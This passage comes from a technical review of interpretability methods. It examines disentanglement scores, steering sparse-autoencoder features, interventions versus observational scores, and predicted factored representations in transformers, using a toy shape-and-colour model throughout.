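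Requiring the map to be linear can miss real structure, because some networks appear to encode concepts non-linearly. It would also reject the curved map that finds colour in the product model, even though the colour information is real. But without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity in the map a gain in agreement justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The map needed for perfect agreement became simpler as the language models trained, so the simplest map that works may be more informative than the success of an unrestricted one.

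For a factorised network, it is reasonable to start with the designed blocks and then allow linear maps. Designers usually claim that particular blocks carry particular factors, and a nonlinear map that reassembles the factors does not test that claim. If only a nonlinear map succeeds, the paper should describe the factors as recoverable by that map. Using a linear map does not rule out the dormant-pathway problem, however, because the swap that showed it used a single linear direction.

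### Steering four concepts

Steering sets a feature to a value the researcher chooses, instead of copying one from another input. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether features that look disentangled can also be used to change one concept at a time. The figures here come from the preprint, whose abstract reaches the same conclusions as the published one.

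Mueller and colleagues generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

The grammar controlled how often two values occurred together, and the main experiments varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. Two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, processed the sentences, and several kinds of sparse autoencoder were trained on the activations.

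The features looked well separated on the DCI scores. Most predicted only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept almost perfectly from the full set. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and probe performance generally levelled off only at about ten features. The mean correlation coefficient was also well short of ideal, and supervised probes did much better than the autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely disturb the others.

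To test this, they chose the feature that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They converted the features back into an activation and added the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering would change the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Two ratios summarise the changes:

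selectivity of a feature = its effect on its own concept value / the sum of its effects on values of other concepts

independence of a concept value = the effect of its own feature on it / the sum of the effects on it of features for other concepts

All effects are absolute sizes, and both ratios leave out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. The table gives the means:

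| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia selectivity | Pythia independence | Gemma selectivity | Gemma independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K, which keeps only the most active features | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Shift, trained on differences between sentences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
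| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect. Steering did push the target concept in the right direction, so the main failure was the side effects, which Mueller and colleagues had not expected. Some individual features were much more selective, with the best in each setting scoring between 0.36 and 1.29.

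The selectivity ratio is easy to misread because its denominator sums side effects over many values. For a past-tense feature, the sum covers nine values of unrelated concepts: two for voice, three for sentiment and four for domain. If the feature's selectivity is 0.25, its side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but the average side effect is a little under half the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average is about 13 per cent. The sum also counts active and passive separately, although a rise in one is a fall in the other. A dataset with more concepts would lower the scores even if each side effect stayed the same size, so selectivity is not comparable across datasets.

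Correlations in the training data do not seem to be the main cause of the side effects. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons. Side effects also appeared when Mueller and colleagues correlated a different pair of concepts, past tense and passive voice.

Other choices in the experiment may have made steering look worse than it has to be. Setting a feature to five times its highest training value puts it far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Choosing features by correlation may also have favoured those that detect a concept in the input over those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found little overlap between these two groups. They also measure effects as changes in a probe's log-odds, whereas *RAVEL* scores the model's own answers. The study shows that clean correlational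 scores do not guarantee selective steering, but because its sentences came from a narrow artificial grammar, it does not show how often steering fails in ordinary use.

### Additive effects can still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features are disjoint, meaning that their effects do not interact. They steered two features separately and added the changes in a concept's log-odds. They steered both features at once and compared the actual change with the sum. Across five steering strengths, the sum predicted the actual change with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00.

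This seems to conflict with the low selectivity, but the small example shows how both can be true. Suppose an autoencoder extracts two features from the leaky model, A for shape and B − 0.1A for colour. These equal *a* and *b* exactly, so they would get perfect disentanglement scores. To convert them back, the autoencoder computes:

A = shape feature

B = colour feature + 0.1 × shape feature

If an object has both factors at −1 and we raise its shape feature to 5, block A rises by 6, from −1 to 5, and block B rises by 0.6, from −1.1 to −0.5. The feature detects only shape, but changing it also changes the colour head's input. If we treat the blocks as the signals for shape and colour, the selectivity is 6/0.6 = 10, which is far better than anything in the table despite this side effect.

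The effects also add up. Raising the colour feature from −1 to +1 moves block B by 2, and raising both features moves it by 2.6, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects, 2 and 0.6. Additivity means that the effect of one feature does not depend on the setting of the other, but each feature can still affect any number of concepts. In a fully linear network, the effects of every pair of features add up this way, however mixed the features are.

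The colour head still gives the right answer here because block B stays negative until the shape feature exceeds 10, so *RAVEL*'s scores would not show this side effect. Log-odds would show it, since the colour signal has lost more than half its strength. A study of a factorised network can report both measures, so that readers know whether a side effect exists and whether it changes any decisions.

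### What observation cannot predict

Researchers usually find features by looking for activations that rise and fall with a behaviour, then use those features to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can go wrong. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the language of Turkey and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that ranked first on a discovery score barely changed this. Deleting the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. (Guo and colleagues selected this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

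They prove that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine the effect of an intervention. The dormant number from the earlier example is 0 for every input, so a head that multiplies it by 2 gives the same answers as a head that multiplies it by −2 or ignores it. Any score based on those inputs and answers is therefore the same for all three heads. But if a researcher raises the number to 1, the sum in the head rises by 2, falls by 2 or stays the same, depending on the head. The proof applies to correlations, probe weights and any other observational score, whenever the average edit moves the representation in a way that the observed inputs do not.

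Researchers with access to the network can better predict the effect of deleting a feature by computing gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes in four pairings of a language model and an autoencoder. When deleting a single feature had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and probes in 17 to 35 per cent. Many of the probes' misses may have been predictions of no change rather than of the wrong direction, because a probe that reads only the last position in a sentence predicts no change for a feature that was never active there.

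Even when the observed data vary along the directions that an intervention changes, a probe can give a wrong estimate of the intervention's effect. Features may be correlated. If science sentences are usually positive, an estimate from a probe that reads only the science feature can include the effect of sentiment. The model's response may also be nonlinear, so the overall trend across inputs may differ from the model's sensitivity at any one input. Deleting a feature also removes more from some inputs than from others, which matters if the model is most sensitive where the feature is most active. Gradients account for these problems when edits are small, but measuring the effect of a large edit still requires running the intervention.

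### Comparing a swap with a real change

Observational evidence supports a claim of association, such as "this feature is active in sentences about science". A swap or steering experiment supports a claim about how that edit affects the readers tested. A counterfactual claim goes further and is about a particular case, such as what the network would have computed for this object if its shape had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

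An interchange intervention does not establish that by itself, because the swapped state may differ from the state that the changed object would have produced. If the researcher can render the changed object, the two can be compared directly. Here the base has both factors at +1, and only its shape changes:

| Model | State after swapping block A | State for the object with only its shape changed |
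|---|---|---|
| Clean: *a*, *b* | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| Leaky: *a*, *b* + 0.1*a* | (−1, +1.1) | (−1, +0.9) |
| Product: *a*, *ab* | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |

The leaky model's heads give the same answers in both states, so *RAVEL*'s scores cannot be used to distinguish the states. But the states differ by 0.2 in block B, which reveals the leak without any probe. Swapping block A in the leaky model changes only the shape answer, but does not reproduce what a change of shape would have done.

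This comparison amounts to Shu and colleagues' consistency test, since it checks whether the colour block changes when colour stays fixed. An exact match for every change of shape would rule out this leak for the combinations in the data. In a trained network the match will only be approximate, so the researcher still has to find out whether any reader responds to the remaining difference.

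## Geometry predicted in advance and unseen combinations of factors

Researchers who inspect a trained network can choose among many layers, directions and thresholds, and some choice will often produce a tidy pattern. A search for directions that flip an answer can find a dormant pathway, and a flexible enough alignment map can fit a network with random weights. Researchers have less of this freedom if they first use the process that generates the data to calculate how many dimensions the network should use and how it should arrange them. The trained network may then turn out not to match their prediction.

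A correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory if it was likely to come true even if the theory were wrong. For example, almost any network that receives the image is likely to contain some information about shape, so correctly predicting this provides little support. Correctly predicting that the network will use ten dimensions provides much more support when a rival theory predicts 242.

### Counting dimensions

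The prediction of ten is about networks that read a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predict the next one. Suppose the tokens are generated by hidden factors that change over time. Earlier tokens then help predict the next one only by giving information about the factors' current state, so an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each possible state. These probabilities are its beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) derives the geometry that these beliefs should have inside a network.

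A factor with three states needs three probabilities, but these sum to 1, so only two can vary freely. Five such factors have 3⁵ = 243 combined states. A joint representation keeps one probability for each combined state and varies in

3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

A factored representation keeps separate probabilities for each factor and varies in

5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

The factored representation saves dimensions but loses information when beliefs about the factors are correlated. In the small example with shape and colour, the joint representation has three dimensions and the factored one has two. Suppose the tokens leave two equally likely possibilities: both factors are +1, or both are −1. The factored representation then assigns 50 per cent to every shape and every colour, as it would if all four objects were equally likely, so it loses the fact that shape and colour agree.

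Shai and colleagues prove that this loss does not occur if beliefs about the factors start out independent and each token updates the belief about each factor separately. They call such factors conditionally independent. The condition is looser than full independence, because one factor's output can influence how another factor changes.

### Eleven dimensions instead of 135

To test the prediction, Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes. Three had three hidden states each, and the other two cannot be described with a finite number of hidden states. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, for a total of ten. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token, numbered from 0 to 431. Nothing in the tokens marked which process had contributed what. The researchers then trained a four-layer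 transformer to predict the next token.

A linear regression from the network's activations closely recovered the beliefs about all five processes. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, this result is consistent with both a factored and a joint representation. The probability that shape is +1 is the sum of the probabilities of the two objects with that shape, so a linear regression can also compute factored beliefs from a joint representation.

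The number of dimensions does distinguish them. Shai and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The untrained network needed about 100. The count fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11. By the same measure, factored beliefs need 10 dimensions and joint beliefs need 135. (The joint figure is below 242 because the beliefs vary much more in some directions than in others.)

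This network had only 120 numbers per position, so it had no room for 135 dimensions. A network with 480 numbers per position is a more convincing test, because it had ample room for the joint representation and still showed the factored pattern. In another experiment, each process depended on the outputs of the ones before it, and the number of dimensions settled at 10.

Recurrent networks matched the prediction of 10 dimensions less well. A simple recurrent network with 32 numbers per layer needed about 10, but one with 64 needed about 16. This is still far from the joint figure, but it shows that the prediction could have failed.

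### What dimensions and angles can detect

The theory also predicts that the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning subspaces at right angles to each other. Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process, held those of the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. They repeated this for each process and compared the results in two ways:

- They added up the dimensions needed for each process and compared the sum with the number needed for all the data together. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined number was 12, which they describe as "approximate but not exact orthogonality".
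- They measured the overlap between pairs of subspaces, which is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. During training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the two main directions of each, which is the number that each process should need.

The table applies these measures to versions of the small example, with shape *a* and colour *b*:

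| Representation | Total dimensions | When only shape varies | When only colour varies | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: *a*, *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky: *a*, *b* + 0.1*a* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Strong leak: *a*, *b* + *a* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product: *a*, *ab* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated: 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*, −0.6*a* + 0.8*b* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint: *a*, *b*, *ab* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

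The total number of dimensions identifies only the joint representation. Comparing the sum of the subspaces' dimensions with the total also identifies the product model, where 2 + 1 is more than 2, but it misses both leaks, where the two are equal. Shai and colleagues treat equality as a sign of orthogonality, although it shows only that the subspaces have no direction in common. The subspaces could still meet at any nonzero angle, so their overlap is the better test.

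The overlap detects the small leak, but a value of 0.01 would be hard to notice in the trained networks, which are only approximately orthogonal. In the rotated model, every measure is perfect even though both coordinates mix shape and colour. Orthogonality therefore supports the claim that separate subspaces exist somewhere in the representation. To support an intended factorisation, we would also need to check that each subspace lies inside the block the designer assigned to it.

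### When the data do not factorise

Shai and colleagues next replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the factors correlated, because a token is informative about every factor if it is genuine and about none if it is random.

In the small example, suppose all four objects are equally likely and a token names the true object half the time and one of the four at random otherwise. After a token for the object with both factors at +1, that object has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the others has probability 0.125. Shape and colour are therefore each +1 with probability 0.75. A factored representation keeps only these two probabilities, so it gives the object a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 instead of 0.625.

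The researchers tried noise levels of up to 50 per cent. At every level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With noise of up to 5 per cent, they stayed close to the factored pattern. With 10 per cent or more, they later expanded, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, even when it makes their predictions worse. The results fit this conclusion, but they may have a simpler explanation. Factored beliefs provide much of the information needed for prediction, so a network that learns whatever reduces its error fastest could pass through a ten-dimensional stage without preferring factored representations. Under either explanation, a network that looks factored early in training may not stay that way, so claims about a finished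 model require measurements of that model.

### Agents that influence each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a simple random machine with hidden states, and its output is the other's next input. The paper proves that an observer who sees both outputs can keep separate beliefs about the two agents, as long as the belief about one of them also includes its latest output. For an agent with three states and another with two states and two possible outputs, the joint representation has 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 dimensions and the factored one has (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5.

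The gap grows quickly with more agents. In a version of the game "telephone", each agent passes messages to the next and contributes nine combinations of state and output. With five agents, the joint representation has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions and the factored one has 5 × 8 = 40. The theories differ less in practice, because the beliefs that arise vary mostly along far fewer dimensions. For five agents, 124 dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance in joint beliefs. For three to five agents, the joint beliefs take up between 2.5 and 11 times as many dimensions as the factored ones, and the trained networks matched the factored number to within one.

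If the observer cannot see one agent's outputs, its beliefs about the two agents become entangled and should take more dimensions to represent. In one set of experiments, the theoretical count rose from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks used 16 on average with full observation and 27 without it. The count rose in all ten comparisons, as predicted, but the networks with full observation used twice the predicted number of dimensions.

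Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of two variables can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so a network that fits such a description is not evidence that two separate agents produced the data. The same process may have several factorisations, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not determine which one a transformer tends to learn.

### A good fit before training

In one of these experiments, a linear regression recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Random weights do not erase the input, and beliefs often depend heavily on the most recent tokens, so a regression can reconstruct much of the beliefs from an untrained network.

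Ehrlich and colleagues do not present the figure as a problem, but it means that an R² of 0.9 in a trained network could be little better than the result for random weights. The unexplained share of the variance is more informative. Here it fell from at most 17 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, an improvement that random weights cannot explain.

A control with shuffled data would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers matched activations with beliefs from other sequences, the regression explained almost nothing at any stage of training. This shows that the regression cannot fit arbitrary targets, but not whether training produced the fit. Testing that requires running the same regression on an untrained network. The dimension count is less vulnerable to this problem, because Shai and colleagues' untrained network needed about 100 dimensions, which clearly failed the prediction.

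### Predicting the result of a patch

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the beliefs, by replacing one agent's belief with its value from another sequence. Bayes' rule gives the exact next-token probabilities that should follow from the new combination of beliefs, so the experiment tests a numerical prediction about the whole output. This is much harder to satisfy by accident than a prediction that the answer will change.

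In the main experiment, the patch moved the output about 98 per cent of the way to the predicted probabilities. When the researchers moved a belief only halfway, the output was far closer to the prediction for the halfway belief than to that for either end. This is strong evidence that the output depends on each agent's belief in the predicted way. But the researchers applied the patch after the last layer, so it tests only the final step from activations to output, not whether earlier layers compute with separate beliefs.

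The patch also failed for some agents, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why. In loops that included one type of agent, the patch covered 69 to 90 per cent of the distance in three cases and moved the output away from the prediction in a fourth.

Ehrlich and colleagues also found that, for patching to succeed, it was crucial to use the directions in which activations move when a belief changes. These come from regressing activations on beliefs, whereas regressing beliefs on activations gives the directions that are best for reading a belief. In their networks, the two kinds of direction had an average overlap of only 0.05. They also differ in the leaky model, where the best formula for reading colour is B − 0.1A, but a change of colour moves only B.

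The agents' own subspaces were not orthogonal, with overlaps between 0.13 and 0.58. Yet patching one agent's belief mostly worked as predicted, including when the researchers removed the part of the patch that overlapped with the other agents' subspaces. Subspaces therefore do not have to be orthogonal for a model to use them separately.

### Withholding a combination

Researchers can also predict how a network will handle inputs absent from its training data. If it was trained on red squares, blue squares and red circles, a representation that separates shape from colour should help it handle blue circles. In the most direct test, researchers train the whole network without certain combinations but keep every individual value in the training data.

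An easier version of this test withholds combinations only from a decoder, without retraining the network. For example, a researcher trains a decoder to predict colour from the network's representations of round objects, then tests it on square ones. Neuroscientists call this accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance, a measure associated with work by Bernardi and colleagues in 2020. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, researchers trained a decoder to identify a task's context from neurons' responses to one set of stimuli, then tested it on another set. By the end of learning, the decoder also worked on the second set.

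A score below chance is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 for prey the person had not chosen. Chance is 0.5, so the second score means the decoder usually gave the opposite answer. The brain activity therefore contained information about the unchosen prey's position, but anything that read it in the same way as the person's own position would usually have got it wrong.

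The leaky model passes the equivalent test for colour. Suppose a colour head learns from three of the four objects, by placing a cut-off midway between the closest values of block B that belong to different colours:

| Withheld object (shape, colour) | Its value in block B | Cut-off learned from the others | Predicted colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1.1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1 |
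| +1, −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | −1.1 | 0 | −1 |

The leak shifts the cut-off slightly, but the prediction is still right in every case. The head generalises to every unseen combination even though block B completely determines the shape.

Cross-condition tests can also miss the leak. Suppose a decoder is trained to read shape from block B using only objects of colour +1, whose values are +1.1 and +0.9. It learns a cut-off at 1.0 and classifies both correctly. For colour −1, both values are below the cut-off, so it predicts shape −1 twice and is right half the time. Chance performance across conditions therefore does not rule out leakage. In the product model, a colour decoder trained on block B for one shape is wrong every time for the other, an extreme version of the reversed result for the unchosen prey.

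### Separate codes that fail on new combinations

A network can also score very well on disentanglement and fail on new combinations. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained models to combine a property of one image with the rest of another, a task that encourages separate codes for each factor. The models they examined most closely typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95. In one dataset, they withheld every image of a square on the right but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. When the models had to reproduce a square on the right, they typically drew an object in the correct place but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse.

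The failure began in the encoder, which gave the unseen combinations codes close to those of familiar ones. Training an encoder directly on the true factor values did not solve this. Disentanglement in the strict sense has to hold over the whole range of inputs, and in these models it broke down on the unseen combinations, so they are not examples of disentanglement without generalisation. Their failure does show that a high score on the training combinations is poor evidence about the unseen ones.

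Success also depends on which factors the researchers withhold. The same kind of model succeeded with unseen combinations of floor colour and wall colour. Those factors affect different pixels, so the model can learn each one separately. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they interact. Earlier work by Montero and others also found that models succeed when a single combination is missing but fail when a whole range of combinations is missing. A paper that reports success on unseen combinations should therefore state which ones it withheld and how many.

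In their spot-drawing experiment, Liang and colleagues removed the encoder from the problem by supplying coordinates that were already separate. To see where the network lost the separation, they measured how each layer responds to small changes in the two coordinates:

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

Here g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of the layer's responses to the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and g_xy is the dot product of the two responses. The score is 1 when the responses are at right angles. Its minimum is 0.5, which it reaches when the responses are equally large and point the same way, so a score of 0.6 is close to the worst possible.

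The score declined with depth, and the layers distorted the withheld region in particular. This is their evidence that later layers remix the coordinates. But some mixing is unavoidable, because a pixel's brightness depends on both coordinates. A declining score is a problem only if the network's way of combining the coordinates fails for new pairs.

Their successful networks are stronger evidence. They added training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing the effect of one coordinate alone. When trained only on stripes, the network drew a cross at unseen positions, but with a few spots added, it learned to draw proper spots there. The number of training images needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the width of the image, whereas with spots alone it grew roughly as the cube of the width. Changing the architecture and adding a penalty that favours simple patterns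 for each coordinate also helped. The version without the penalty had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on withheld ones, so choosing a model by its error on familiar positions would have picked the worst one for new combinations.

Disentangled inputs were not enough for generalisation, since the coordinates were in separate units even when the network failed to generalise. Disentanglement isn't necessary either, since the leaky model's colour head handles every unseen combination. In *FlowComposer*, a less clear example, the model still recognised some new attribute-object pairs despite its leaky branches. Success on withheld combinations is evidence that the readers tested can handle them, but the blocks may still leak. Failure doesn't show that the blocks leak, because a later layer may have caused it.
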